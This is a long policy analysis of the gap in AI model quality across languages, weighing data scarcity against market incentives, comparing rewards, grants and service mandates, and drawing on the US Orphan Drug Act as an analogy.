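The result may not extend to poorer languages, because most of the 30 tested are official languages of European states, with schools, publishers and public institutions behind them. Hakimov and colleagues ran each test once, and native speakers checked the translated games in only six languages. They also compared quality with footprint and with text separately, without controlling for the other. The footprint measures the size of a market rather than each speaker's income. Maltese, for example, has a tiny footprint because it has few speakers, not because they are poor.

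Comparing rich and poor speakers of the same language avoids part of this problem, because the amount of text is the same for both. *Voice of India* (2026) found only small differences in speech recognition by income, with slightly more errors for richer speakers, perhaps because they mix languages more. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), systems made the fewest errors for affluent English speakers, but most did worst with the middle group rather than the poorest. But a company can't easily sell different speech recognition to rich and poor speakers of one language, so these results are better evidence of how people talk than of which markets the company favors.

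### Scarce data or weak revenue

The evidence that data matters is more consistent. In *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026), measures of a language's digital resources best predicted how accurately three models answered questions about it, and similarity to English also helped predict accuracy. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) found that available data and the number of speakers mattered more than grammatical complexity. Across the 14 languages of AfroBench-Lite, GPT-4o generally performed better in languages with more web text, with a rank correlation of 0.85 for sorting texts by topic and 0.64 for translation.

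The price of using a model also seems to be more closely related to the amount of data in a language than to its speakers' income. Finnish speakers are rich by world standards, but Hakimov and colleagues found that models split a Finnish word into about twice as many tokens as an English one. Finnish words are long, which exaggerates the difference, but poverty is unlikely to explain it.

However, the amount of data itself depends on income. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) found that countries with a larger share of world income also have a larger share of the images in five collections of captioned images. *TiEBe* (2025) found that models answered questions about notable events more accurately for richer countries, especially when the questions were in local languages. The paper suggests that economic development shapes the training data more than population does.

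Income can therefore affect quality in two ways. Richer societies publish more, which gives AI companies free training material whether or not they care about that market. Richer customers also give a company a reason to buy data, hire raters and test its models. Only the second is a market incentive. To isolate it, a researcher would have to compare languages with the same amount of freely available text. Comparing languages with the same amount of text in a company's training data wouldn't work, because buying text is one way a company responds to revenue.

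Scarce data and weak revenue can also combine to cause a gap. Suppose a company would earn an extra $500,000 from each of two languages if it served them better. Improving the first would cost $300,000 because the company can gather enough text from the web, while improving the second would cost $2 million because it would have to commission recordings. The company improves only the first. The difference in data explains why it treats the two languages differently, but it would improve the second too if that language brought in five times as much extra revenue.

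Researchers could better separate the effect of revenue from that of available text by following languages over time, as Acemoglu and Linn did with drug markets. If a company's revenue from a language rose sharply while the amount of free text barely changed, an unusually fast improvement in quality would point to revenue. Anthropic's work on Indian languages while its revenue in India doubled is the kind of case to study, but its models also improved in Yoruba over the same period. Researchers would need to know how much the company spent on each language to distinguish a response to the Indian market from general progress.

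## The rival remedies: pay for results, fund the work, or require service

A funder who believes AI companies neglect speakers of some language can offer a reward to whoever improves a model for them, or pay a team to do the work. A government can also require companies to serve those speakers.

People who favor rewards argue that a foundation officer can't easily tell which of ten teams will build a good Yoruba model, and that every grant applicant has a reason to sound confident. With a reward, the officer doesn't have to choose a team in advance. Teams that doubt their chances stay away, and if every team fails, the foundation keeps its money. Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster made this case for vaccines in *Strong Medicine* (2004).

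Supporters of funding the work say the missing input is data that everyone can use. In *Donors commit $10M to include African languages in AI models*, Cheney (2025) quotes Zameer Brey of the Gates Foundation, who wants to build language data as "a global good" for all model builders. One expert told Rethink Priorities, a research organization that studied the obstacles for a large philanthropic funder, that the competition to profit from such data was like the "Hunger Games". Small local groups may be best placed to collect new data, but they can't pay for years of work in the hope of a later reward.

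A duty to provide service needs no donor. A company with 50 million paying customers could recover the cost of a required $2 million improvement by charging each of them four cents, once. Supporters also argue that people who depend on a service shouldn't have to wait for a foundation to take an interest in them.

Schlaepfer (2026), in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Should Tackle the AI Language Gap*, proposes milder measures. Governments could make investment in languages a condition of public contracts, and national archives and broadcasters could offer their recordings only to developers who promise to improve service in the language. A developer might do without the recordings if the market is small, so Schlaepfer wants language communities to form alliances and bargain together.

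### Who knows, who pays and who owns the result

A reward isn't automatically cheaper than a grant. If a $2 million project has a 40% chance of success, a foundation that funds many such projects spends $5 million for each one that works. A developer who looks only at profit will try for a reward if:

chance of success × reward > cost

At a 40% chance, the reward has to exceed $5 million, so the foundation saves nothing. It saves money only when developers know something about their chances of success that it doesn't. Suppose half the teams have an 80% chance, the other half have a 10% chance, and only the teams know which they are. Grants given at random succeed 45% of the time and cost about $4.4 million per success. A reward of $3 million attracts the strong teams, who can expect $2.4 million, and deters the weak ones, who can expect $300,000. The foundation then pays $3 million per success.

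Rewards can also be expensive because developers may know more about costs than the funder does. Jacaranda Health, the Kenyan nonprofit that adapted a model for pregnant women, spent about $50,000 learning how to fine-tune a model (train an existing one further for a particular use). According to Rethink Priorities, each additional language then cost about $3,000. If a funder had based its reward on the first project and offered $50,000 per language, it would have paid nearly 17 times the cost of each later one, whereas a grant that covered expenses would have paid $3,000. The funder could ask teams to bid the smallest reward they would accept, but that works only if several capable teams take part.

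A reward also leaves the developer with the risk. Google could easily absorb a $2 million loss, but a local nonprofit would have to borrow the money or find an investor. If the investor wanted an expected return of 50%, the reward needed to attract a strong team would rise from $2.5 million to $3.75 million. Some of the necessary work is also slow. Another expert interviewed by Rethink Priorities described community projects that recorded speech in very low-resource languages for years but produced only a few hours of usable audio.

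Letting several teams compete makes success more likely but requires a larger reward. If two strong teams try for one reward, the chance that at least one succeeds is 96%, but each has only a 48% chance of winning. The reward then has to exceed about $4.2 million to attract both, and the teams may duplicate much of each other's work.

| | Reward for results | Grant for work | Duty on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
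| Who chooses the developer | Developers put themselves forward | The funder | Nobody, since every covered company must act |
| Who pays if the work fails | The developer | The funder | The company and its customers |
| Who usually owns the result | The developer | Everyone, if the license is open | Each company owns its own version |
| What the funder or regulator has to get right | The test and the size of the reward | The choice of team and task | The standard and the exemptions |

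Ownership matters most when several companies could use the same resource. In the earlier example, a set of recordings cost $2 million and was worth $1 million to each of three companies. A grant with an open license pays for the recordings once. If a duty led each company to make its own, they would spend $6 million in total, unless they agreed to share. A reward could also require open publication, but it would then have to be larger, because the winner would give up any advantage the recordings gave it over its rivals.

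### Paying for the wrong thing

A reward can fail because the test measures the wrong thing. Jacaranda has had considerable success with one of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models, although the model scored only 34.8% in English on IrokoBench, a set of logic, math and knowledge tests. Such a model can still sort incoming questions by urgency and choose among answers that people have written in advance. A reward that required a high IrokoBench score would have paid nothing for it.

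A model can also do well on a general exam and still fail its users. Cheney describes a South African project to build an HIV chatbot for girls and young women. The team found that language models didn't recognize a common word for a sexually transmitted disease in men. A translated exam would probably not have included that word.

Grants can also fund the wrong task. Rikin Gandhi, who runs Digital Green, a nonprofit that advises farmers, told Rethink Priorities that agricultural research money goes mainly to staple crops such as maize. Only about 1% of the questions farmers send his service concern maize, and the rest are about crops such as coffee, avocado, mango and chili. A team with a grant to collect maize data could deliver everything it promised and still help very few of these farmers. This is a reason to let organizations that already serve a group decide what data to collect, however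 the funder pays them.

### What grants have paid for

Rethink Priorities estimates very roughly that donors and aid agencies have committed $302 million since 2017 to AI projects in low- and middle-income countries, or about $33 million a year. Only part of that has gone to language projects. Going by Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent about $33 million on computing and infrastructure every seven or eight hours in the third quarter of 2026.

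The African language projects are smaller still. In February 2025 a group of donors, including the Gates Foundation and the governments of Germany, Britain and Canada, pledged $10 million. Brey said then that covering about 40 African languages would cost $50 million over four years, or $1.25 million per language. The donors were in talks with Masakhane, a grassroots network of African language researchers, about running a central hub for the work. There is now a Masakhane African Languages Hub, which helps decide where money should go. The wider network has published datasets for several tasks, including one in 21 languages for training models to recognize the names of people and places.

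The Hub is also a partner in LINGUA Africa, a grant program whose other backers are Microsoft, the Gates Foundation and Google's charitable arm. Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* lists three kinds of grant, each combining cash with cloud computing credits.

| Purpose | Cash, up to | Computing credits, up to |
|---|---|---|
| Creating data | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Building models or tools | $100,000 | $100,000 |
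| Using them in a real service | $250,000 | $400,000 |

Every grant recipient must publish some openly licensed resources. Even the largest standard data grant is worth less than a tenth of Brey's $1.25 million, so a language would need many of them or another source of money. Applications closed in June 2026, and it is too early to judge what the projects have achieved.

The older Lacuna Fund has awarded about $30 million for labeled datasets on language, health and farming. It is easy to count such datasets but much harder to find out whether they improved anyone's service, partly because AI companies rarely say exactly what they train on.

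Rethink Priorities considered 23 ways for funders to help and had at least medium confidence in only one, helping nonprofits fine-tune leading models for languages such as Swahili. Even that approach could soon be outdated. Jay Patel, Jacaranda's director of technology, said he wouldn't take the same route if he were starting today. For languages with much less text, Rethink Priorities would pay people to collect data, because it expects companies to see almost no revenue in them. These rankings reflect the judgment of three researchers after a short review, and most of their interviews were with people whose projects had survived.

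Uyi Stewart of Data.org warned Cheney that without enough trained AI specialists in Africa, large technology companies would be the main users of African datasets. Whether that is a failure depends on the aim. A Hausa speaker benefits if ChatGPT gets better at Hausa, whoever collected the recordings. But a donor who funded open data to build up African companies may instead have lowered the costs of their strongest competitors.

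### Models built with public money

Governments can also pay for whole models. In December 2023 Singapore committed S$70 million to a two-year national program that includes SEA-LION, a family of open models for Southeast Asian languages. AI Singapore, a government-backed research program, trained the first versions from scratch and has built later ones on open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba.

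Longpre and colleagues' results support adapting an existing model instead of training one from scratch for any language with less than about 144 billion tokens of text. The South African company Lelapa AI trained InkubaLM from scratch for five African languages with only 1.9 billion tokens, using computing credits from Microsoft. Rethink Priorities advises funders against such projects because it expects small models to be weaker than adapted ones and to cost more per language.

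A government may have other reasons to pay for a national model, such as keeping its schools and hospitals from depending on a foreign company that could raise its prices or withdraw. India is adding 20,000 advanced chips to its publicly supported computing capacity, according to *The Big Picture* (2026), by the consultancy The Asia Group. Sarvam AI, which takes part in the government's program for national models, has introduced a model with 105 billion parameters that supports 22 Indian languages. Even if ChatGPT served every Indian language well, a public model could be worth paying for to reduce dependence on foreign companies. But a national model that few people use does little to correct neglect, even if it makes the country more independent.

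### A duty to make services accessible

The European Accessibility Act, a directive that EU countries have had to apply since June 2025, requires many consumer products and services to work for people with disabilities. These include computers, smartphones, online shops, consumer banking, e-books and phone services. The act has no separate category for chatbots, but a bank that serves customers through a chatbot would normally have to make it accessible as part of the banking service.

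The Act lets a company claim an exemption from a requirement that would impose a disproportionate burden. The company must assess the burden against the Act's criteria, which include the cost of complying relative to its total costs and turnover, and the estimated benefit to people with disabilities, taking into account how often they use the service. This is close to the test for neglect set out earlier, but the company makes the first assessment itself and has an interest in finding that the cost is high. Service providers with fewer than ten employees and at most €2 million in turnover or assets are exempt altogether.

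Where a function requires the user to speak and no more specific rule applies, the Act requires the company to offer a way of using it without speaking. The company can comply by adding a keyboard, which helps people with atypical speech who can type, but it doesn't have to make its voice assistant understand them. The duty also covers only disability, so a chatbot that writes poor Maltese doesn't breach it.

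There is still little evidence of what the Act has cost or changed. Most EU countries missed the 2022 deadline for writing it into national law, and the Act leaves enforcement to national authorities. Accessibility was poor to begin with. In early 2025 WebAIM, a nonprofit group at Utah State University, scanned the home pages of a million popular websites and found accessibility errors on 94.8% of them. Technical guidelines had existed since 1999, and several countries already had laws that applied to some of these sites. An automatic scan misses some errors and counts trivial ones, but the result suggests that publishing a standard achieves little unless somebody checks whether companies follow it.

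### A charge on every phone bill

American telephone policy separates the duty to pay from the duty to serve. Under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, phone companies pay a share of their revenue from interstate and international calls into the Universal Service Fund, and most add the charge to their customers' bills. The fund spends about $8 billion a year on support for companies that serve rural areas where service is expensive, discounts for people on low incomes, and connections for schools, libraries and rural clinics. A company with few customers therefore doesn't have to bear the whole cost of serving an expensive area.

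The charge rose from less than 6% of companies' relevant revenue in 2000 to more than 35% in 2025, largely because people moved from phone calls to internet services that it doesn't cover. Some of the spending also did very little to connect more households. The economists Gregory Rosston and Bradley Wimmer estimated in 2000 that ending all the subsidies for high-cost areas would reduce the number of households with a telephone by only about half a percent. Most rural households would have kept their phones at a higher price, so the subsidy was a costly way to connect people who would otherwise have had no phone.

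A related scheme deals more directly with atypical speech. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 required phone companies to provide relay services, in which an operator helps a person with a hearing or speech disability make a call. Since 2001, these services have had to include operators who are trained to understand speech that is hard to follow and who repeat the caller's words to the other person. Few people use this service, and phone companies would be unlikely to offer it for the revenue. Phone customers as a whole pay for it through their bills.

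A government could fund AI improvements in the same way. A levy of 0.1% on $100 billion of AI revenue would raise $100 million a year, enough for 50 improvements at $2 million each. Officials would still have to decide whether to spend the money on grants or rewards. A levy would work only for governments with jurisdiction over large AI revenues. The United States could raise the money easily, but Benin, where many of the world's Fongbe speakers live, couldn't.

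A direct duty has another weakness in small countries, which a company can leave if complying costs more than it earns there. And in the model by Luan and colleagues, a company that has to provide equal quality may do so partly by lowering quality for the group it served better.

### The New Delhi commitments

AI companies have so far made promises rather than accepted duties. At the India AI Impact Summit on February 19, 2026, the Indian government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group names eleven signatories, of which seven work internationally (Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere) and four are Indian (Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket).

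They promised to study how people use AI and to publish anonymized totals by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. They also promised to improve how they test AI across languages, cultures and local uses. Digital Watch's *Global South at the heart of India AI plan* adds that this includes developing datasets and tests in underrepresented languages.

The second promise is about measuring service, and a company could keep it without improving its service in any language. The commitments are voluntary and set no minimum number of languages. According to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*, companies are free to choose their tools and methods. Two companies could therefore publish results that nobody can compare. Signatories can report progress through a voluntary system that grew out of the G7's work on AI, and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries,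 publishes the reports. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Nolan's (2026) *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, welcomed having any commitments at all and hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

Some signatories have published relevant work since then, including Anthropic's latest exam scores by language and its July study of Claude's values. But Anthropic was already publishing such scores in October 2025, so the commitments didn't start the practice. Its published list omits 27 of the languages its current exam is available in, though adding them would cost little. The list includes only two of the ten Indian languages for which Anthropic gathered better training data, Hindi and Bengali.

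Three days before the commitments, Anthropic said it was working with two organizations to build tests of farming and legal tasks in Indian languages, and that it intended to let others use them. These tests could be more informative than a translated exam. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include several signatories, cited the commitments in its July brief on multilingual safety testing.

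Microsoft's grants for African languages also fit the second promise, although the company was already moving in that direction. Two days before the commitments, Microsoft's *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide* (2026) said the company was on pace to invest $50 billion in poorer regions by 2030, in a program that included work on languages and on measuring AI use. That total also covers infrastructure and training people, so it gives little indication of how much will go to languages.

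Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call the commitments a massive step forward but want independent researchers to do some of the testing and companies to publish detailed results regularly. They cite a Microsoft Research review that found that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one test. They also warn against translating English tests. Tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in the West, so a translated health exam might omit questions that Indian patients have.

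Better tests would help whichever remedy a government or donor prefers, because funders need them to pay for results and regulators need them to enforce a standard of service. Publishing results by language might also embarrass companies into improving, at very little public cost. If the signatories publish comparable scores before the Geneva summit, and performance in the weakest languages then improves faster than it did before 2026, the case for spending public money will be weaker.

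### Evidence that would favor each remedy

The case for rewards would be stronger if funders were poor at choosing teams. Foundations could check this by comparing reviewers' scores for past applications with how well the funded projects performed. If the scores barely predicted success, letting teams judge their own chances would be worth paying for. Researchers would also have to show that a model's test results match what speakers find useful, since otherwise rewards would pay for high test scores rather than useful models.

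Researchers could test the case for grants by tracking how well commercial models handle certain languages after someone releases a large open dataset in them. If several companies' models improved in those languages, but not in similar languages without new data, a lack of shared data was probably the obstacle. If the models didn't improve, companies may have lacked a reason to use the data, in which case giving them more wouldn't help. Donors could make such a study much easier by choosing at random which of several equally suitable languages to fund first.

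The European Accessibility Act exempts the smallest service providers, so researchers could study the effect of a legal duty by comparing the websites of firms just above the size limit with those of firms just below it. If the larger firms' sites became much easier to use, at a modest cost and without firms withdrawing services, a similar duty on AI companies would look more promising. Regulators might still be unable to write an enforceable standard for something as hard to define as good Yoruba.

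## What the Orphan Drug Act achieved

The best-known attempt to get companies to serve small groups is the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewards companies that succeed and helps pay for the attempt. Before 1983, drug makers sometimes had a promising treatment for a rare disease but didn't develop it, because they couldn't patent it or because clinical trials would have cost more than it could earn. In *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization* (2006), Yin describes how patient groups and doctors lobbied for a law to rescue these "orphaned" drugs. A congressional survey had found that companies brought only ten drugs for rare diseases to market in the previous decade.

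### What companies receive

At first the Act applied only if a company could show that US sales wouldn't repay the cost of a drug. Companies barely responded, and observers blamed the difficulty of proving that a drug would lose money. So in 1984 Congress also let drugs qualify if the disease affected fewer than 200,000 people in the United States. *The Orphan Drug Act at 35* (Bagley, Berger and colleagues, 2019) quotes government inspectors who called this number arbitrary and traced it to estimates of how many people had narcolepsy and multiple sclerosis. The original rule covered only drugs that companies had no commercial reason to make. The patient limit is much easier for officials to check, but it also lets in drugs that would be profitable without help.

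A company first asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, for an orphan designation. It must show that the disease is rare and that there is a scientific reason to expect the drug to work. It can then claim a tax credit on the cost of clinical trials, which Congress cut from 50% to 25% in 2017. The credit is push funding, since a company can claim it even if the drug fails. The FDA also gives grants for some research on rare diseases and waives its fee for reviewing the drug. The Scientist's *The Orphan Drug Act Turns 25* put that fee at $1 million per application in 2008.

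The pull incentive is market exclusivity. For seven years after approving an orphan drug, the FDA won't approve another company's version for the same use unless that company shows its version is better. This period runs alongside any patents, so exclusivity helps only when the patents are weak or expire first. Bagley and colleagues cite a study in which the exclusivity outlasted every patent for 50% of orphan drugs approved between 1985 and 1994, but for only 18% of those approved between 2005 and 2014.

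In 2021 a federal appeals court extended this protection to the whole disease, so one company's approval to sell a drug for adults with a rare muscle disorder blocked another company's approval to sell the same drug for children. Wilson Sonsini's *Congress Reauthorizes the Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher Program* explains that Congress reversed this in February 2026. Exclusivity now covers only the approved use within a disease, even for drugs the FDA approved before the change. This makes the reward smaller but lets other companies serve patients the first one left out.

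In terms of the earlier inequality, the tax credit, fee waiver and grants reduce the fixed cost, while exclusivity raises the income per patient. A company breaks even when:

patients × yearly margin × years without rivals = cost × (1 − tax credit)

Estimates in *The Economics of Pharmaceutical Development* (Matheny, 2013) imply that clinical trials cost about $600 million for each drug that reaches the market, including trials of drugs that fail. Suppose a company faces this cost, earns a margin of $10,000 a year from each patient, and has a patent that will keep rivals out for five years. The table shows how many patients it needs to recover the cost.

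| Help from the Act | Patients needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 12,000 |
| Fee waiver worth $1 million | 11,980 |
| 25% tax credit | 9,000 |
| Seven years of exclusivity | 8,600 |
| 50% tax credit | 6,000 |
| Exclusivity and 25% credit | 6,400 |
| Exclusivity and 50% credit | 4,300 |

Like the fee waiver, a grant reduces the number needed by 20 for each $1 million. If the patent had ten years left, exclusivity would add nothing. Trials for rare diseases may cost less than $600 million because they enroll fewer people, or more because those people are hard to find.

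The price matters more than anything in the table. If the company earned $100,000 a year from each patient instead of $10,000, it would need only 1,200 patients, even without help.

### Why a rising count proves little

Fermaglich and Miller (2023), who work at the FDA office that runs the program, counted 6,340 designations by the end of 2022. Of these, 882 had led to at least one approval, covering 392 diseases in total. Some drugs appear more than once among the 882 because they have designations for several diseases. Bagley and colleagues compare the ten approvals in the decade before the Act with 274 orphan drugs from 2006 to 2015.

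Much else changed over those years. Scientists finished sequencing the human genome in 2003, which helped them find the causes of rare diseases and target drugs at them. Companies obtained fewer than 100 designations a year until then and now obtain several hundred. Insurers also became willing to pay far higher prices. Since 1983, companies have also had a reason to describe a drug's use as rare whenever they can, which raises the count even if they develop nothing new.

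Matheny describes a study by Heemstra and colleagues, which found that the average number of medical papers about each rare disease quadrupled from 330 in 1976–1983 to 1,319 in 2000–2007. But medical publishing as a whole grew about as fast, so the researchers couldn't infer anything about the Act's effect from the increase.

### Clinical trials, prescriptions and deaths

Yin compared diseases that qualified for the Act's benefits with uncommon diseases that were not quite rare enough to qualify. He used a list of 1,177 diseases that the National Organization for Rare Disorders, a patient group, had drawn up soon after the Act passed, so companies couldn't have invented new categories to fit the rules. Of these, 1,023 stayed below 200,000 patients throughout the study and 148 stayed above. He searched trade publications for new clinical trials between 1981 and 1994.

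New trials for the rare diseases rose from 16 in 1983 to 38 in 1984, while those for the comparison diseases fell from 24 to 22. Yin estimated that, over the whole period after the Act, companies started 68% more trials for rare diseases than they would have without it. The US National Institutes of Health funded the study.

In the first three years, the yearly number of new trials nearly tripled relative to the comparison group, but the increase later shrank to less than half of that. For diseases with fewer than 100,000 patients, most of the increase faded. Yin concludes that companies had mainly tested drugs they already had. *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (Yin, 2008), the published version, adds that a tax credit lowers costs without raising revenue, so it does less where potential revenue is small. The contrast with rare diseases that have more patients is shaky, however,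 because only nine diseases on the list had between 100,000 and 200,000 patients.

Yin also followed six diseases, including AIDS and multiple sclerosis, whose patient numbers grew past the threshold. After these diseases lost orphan status, companies started about 30% fewer trials for them. The diseases passed the threshold in different years, which makes it less likely that some other event caused the decline, though six is a small sample.

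Because more trials don't necessarily make patients healthier, Lichtenberg and Waldfogel (2009), in *Does Misery Love Company*, looked at prescriptions and deaths. Until 1983, the numbers of orphan drugs and other drugs had grown at about the same rate. By 1998 there were more than five times as many orphan drugs as in 1979, but fewer than twice as many others. The two economists used surveys of doctors' offices to calculate how often a patient with each condition received a prescription before the Act and long after it, and death records to measure lifespans. An earlier version of the paper, Lichtenberg and Waldfogel (2003), reports that drug use and longevity both grew faster for people with rare diseases, and faster still where doctors prescribed many orphan drugs.

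This is encouraging, but a scientific breakthrough could produce both new drugs and longer lives without the Act. Better diagnosis could also make patients appear to live longer by adding milder cases to the records. NBER's *Orphan Drugs Cure Rare Diseases* summarizes related work in which Lichtenberg estimated that each additional orphan drug prevented 211 deaths in the following year. That is evidence that the drugs are valuable, but it doesn't show that they exist because of the Act. Lichtenberg (2011) later studied early deaths from rare diseases in the United States and France with funding from the American Enterprise Institute, Novartis and Pfizer, and wrote that the funders had no control over the results.

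Matheny, working with the economist Brad Herring, compared prescribing for diseases just below and just above the Act's threshold of 200,000 patients. If the Act increases the use of drugs, doctors should prescribe noticeably more for diseases just below the threshold. Matheny found no significant difference in surveys from 1985, 1996 and 2006. One suggested explanation is that exclusivity allowed companies to raise the prices of older drugs, and the resulting drop in their use canceled out the benefit of new ones.

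This result has other possible explanations. The surveys cover doctors' offices and miss drugs that patients receive in hospital. Companies can also get orphan status for part of a disease whose prevalence is just above the threshold, which would make any break there harder to detect. Matheny also makes a fair objection to Yin's study, that common diseases may be harder to treat, since fewer people would have them if they were easy to treat.

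The most convincing evidence is that the Act increased the number of trials in the 1980s. Bagley and colleagues think this evidence is a poor guide to the Act's effect today, because prices and technology have changed so much. They accept that fewer orphan drugs would be developed without the Act, but believe that a growing share of the money rewards work that companies would have done anyway.

### Which patients gained

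Cancer patients have done best. Fermaglich and Miller found that cancers account for 38% of the 882 initial approvals, including 19 for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. HIV has the most approvals of any single disease, with 23, although it is now too common in the United States to count as rare. Cystic fibrosis has eight, and people with the disease live much longer than they used to, partly because of orphan drugs that act on its cause.

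Companies have repeatedly chosen the same diseases. 5% of the diseases with a designation account for 46% of all designations and 37% of initial approvals. But commercial interest doesn't guarantee a treatment. Pancreatic cancer has attracted 185 designations, more than any other disease, but only four have led to an approval.

Researchers have identified between 7,000 and 10,000 rare diseases, so the 392 with an approved drug are about 5% of them. The share of patients with a treatment may well be higher, since companies tend to choose diseases with more patients, but Fermaglich and Miller left that question to future research. An approved drug may relieve symptoms without curing the disease or slowing it.

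### High prices and subdivided diseases

In 2015 the median orphan drug cost nearly $100,000 a year in the United States, almost 20 times the median for other drugs, according to Bagley and colleagues. They explain that insurers find it hard to refuse the only treatment for a severe disease, especially when few people need it and the total bill is small. In one large insurer's records, orphan drugs rose from 7.3% of spending on brand-name drugs in 1995–2005 to 20.6% in 2006–2016. Those figures do not account for manufacturers' rebates and omit many drugs given in hospital.

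Drug prices can stay high after patents and exclusivity end. A generic manufacturer knows that the original manufacturer would cut its price to keep its customers, and sales in a small market may then not cover the cost of entering. If the original manufacturer expects to have no competitors anyway, seven years of exclusivity add little to its incentive to develop the drug, and the tax credit may just increase its profit.

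A company can also make a common disease look rare by seeking approval for only some of the people who have it. Yin gives the example of Titan Pharmaceuticals, which obtained orphan status for a treatment for late-stage Parkinson's disease, although Parkinson's as a whole isn't rare. Once a drug is on the market, doctors may prescribe it for other patients, but the manufacturer can't advertise those uses.

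Some subdivisions make medical sense. To separate these from attempts to get around the threshold, Yin considered where companies would gain most by subdividing. They have no need to split a disease that is already rare. If a disease affects millions, they lose more by being unable to advertise to most patients than they gain from the tax credit. They gain most from subdividing diseases with just over 200,000 patients. Yin found that after the Act, companies subdivided diseases with up to 500,000 patients much more often, relative to larger ones. Doctors also prescribed the resulting drugs more than three times as often as other orphan drugs approved for the same number of patients.

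Yin first estimated that at least 25% of the trials the Act generated were for artificially subdivided diseases, including at least 10% that companies would have run anyway under another label. The published study, *R&D policy, agency costs and innovation in personalized medicine* (Yin, 2009), found less relabeling. Drugs for subdivisions of common diseases made up half of the total response, but only a tenth of that half would have happened without the Act, so about 5% of the response was relabeled work.

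Targeted cancer drugs have since made subdivision more common. Lung cancer affects hundreds of thousands of Americans, but the drug osimertinib has orphan status because its approval is limited to tumors with particular mutations. Mooney, Kesselheim and Rome (2025) mention osimertinib in *US Spending on High-Revenue Rare Disease Drugs in 2022*. They found that 19 of the 100 drugs with the highest US sales in 2022 were approved only for rare diseases. These 19 drugs cost $45.1 billion, or 7.5% of all spending on prescription drugs, and half of them had about 17,000 users or fewer.

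Arnold Ventures, the Commonwealth Fund and the Kaiser Permanente Institute for Health Policy paid for that study. It started from the 100 best-selling drugs, so it doesn't show what a typical orphan drug earns. High sales also don't prove that the incentive was unnecessary, since a company has to decide whether to fund trials before it knows which drugs will succeed. In AJMC's *Rethinking Orphan Drug Policy for Modern Innovation* (2026), the consultant Kristi Martin discusses asking companies to repay the tax credit if a drug brings in at least $1 billion a year. The government would recover money from the biggest sellers and still share the cost of drugs that fail. But companies would expect to earn less from a rare big success, and the hope of one may be what persuades them to try.

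Defenders of the Act reply that the remaining need is far greater than the waste. Saltonstall, Ross and Kim (2024) call it one of the most successful US laws for stimulating medical innovation, and point out that 95% of rare diseases still have no approved treatment. Fermaglich and Miller cite the same figure against the complaint that companies now neglect common diseases in favor of rare ones. Bagley and colleagues, though often critical, see a benefit in approving a drug for additional rare diseases. Without that approval, doctors could often still prescribe the drug, but they would have less evidence that it worked, and insurers might refuse to pay.

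The 95% figure shows how many diseases still need a drug, but not that this Act is the way to get those drugs developed. After 40 years, the remaining diseases may be those where the science is too weak or the patients too few for the Act's incentives to make a difference.

### The Medicare exemption

A recent change in the law offers another test of how strongly companies respond to expected revenue. The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 allowed Medicare, the public insurer for elderly and disabled Americans, to negotiate the prices of some of the drugs on which it spends most. The Act exempted orphan drugs designated for only one rare disease. A drug would lose the exemption if it received a designation for a second disease, so companies now had a reason to avoid second designations but no such reason to avoid first ones.

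The results fit this prediction. BioSpace's *IRA Leaves Orphan Drugs Stranded Even as Regulators Promise Progress* reports an analysis by the National Pharmaceutical Council, a research group funded by drug companies. After the law passed, the number of drugs receiving a first designation each year stayed about the same, but the number going on to receive a second fell by 48%. The council called its findings exploratory because it had followed drugs for at most 18 months and the Covid-19 pandemic may have affected the figures.

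Research may also fall less than designations do. A company could keep studying a drug for a second disease without applying for the designation, though it would lose the tax credit.

Two months after the law passed, Alnylam canceled a late-stage trial of vutrisiran for Stargardt disease, a rare eye condition, and told BioSpace that the exemption was the reason. The drug was already on sale for another rare disease and brought in more than $970 million in 2024. If negotiation had reduced that by 10%, Alnylam would have lost $97 million a year, so the second use would have had to earn more than that to be worth adding. Amylyx, which was testing a drug for two rare diseases, said the issue hadn't come up for that drug.

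In July 2025 Congress widened the exemption to cover drugs for any number of rare diseases, provided they have no approval for a common one. If the old rule had discouraged companies from seeking second designations, the number of these should now recover. Patterson, McKeefer and Finegold, who work for the National Pharmaceutical Council, counted 27 drugs that received a second designation in the following six months. Fifteen were for rare cancers, and at least 12 of the designations were for conditions affecting fewer than 50,000 Americans. But they gave no comparable count for the months before the change, so we can't yet tell whether the number rose.

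The wider exemption also costs the government money. BioCentury's *Pitched as savior for small biotechs, Orphan Cures Act boosts big pharmas* (2025) reports that it protects some best-selling drugs from price negotiation. Ten of the 19 drugs that Mooney and colleagues studied had approvals for more than one rare condition, so the old exemption wouldn't have covered them. Medicare patients accounted for $23.6 billion of the spending on the 19 drugs in 2022, and a 10% price cut across all of them would save more than $2 billion a year. The government is giving up such large savings on existing drugs to encourage new uses, and it doesn't yet know how many new uses it will get.

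### Paying for what would not have happened

Whether the Act is good value depends heavily on what companies would have developed without it. Companies claimed an estimated $2.3 billion in orphan tax credits in 2017, when the rate was still 50%. The FDA granted 77 orphan approvals that year, including new uses and new formulations of existing drugs. That comes to about $30 million per approval, though many of the credits were for trials of drugs that were still years from approval or would never reach it.

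If Yin's estimate from the 1980s still held, the Act would be responsible for about 40% of the trials, and each additional approval would cost taxpayers about $75 million in credits. If the Act were responsible for only 10%, each additional approval would cost about $300 million. Neither figure includes what patients and insurers pay if exclusivity keeps prices high. Many rare-disease treatments could be worth that much, but the government is committing billions of dollars a year without a recent estimate of how many additional treatments result.

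The Orphan Drug Act has a fairly encouraging record for small groups with good insurance. It probably brought some treatments to market that companies would otherwise not have pursued, and a few thousand patients can now attract a company if insurers will pay $100,000 a year for each of them. Incentives like these work best when a product is already close to profitable.

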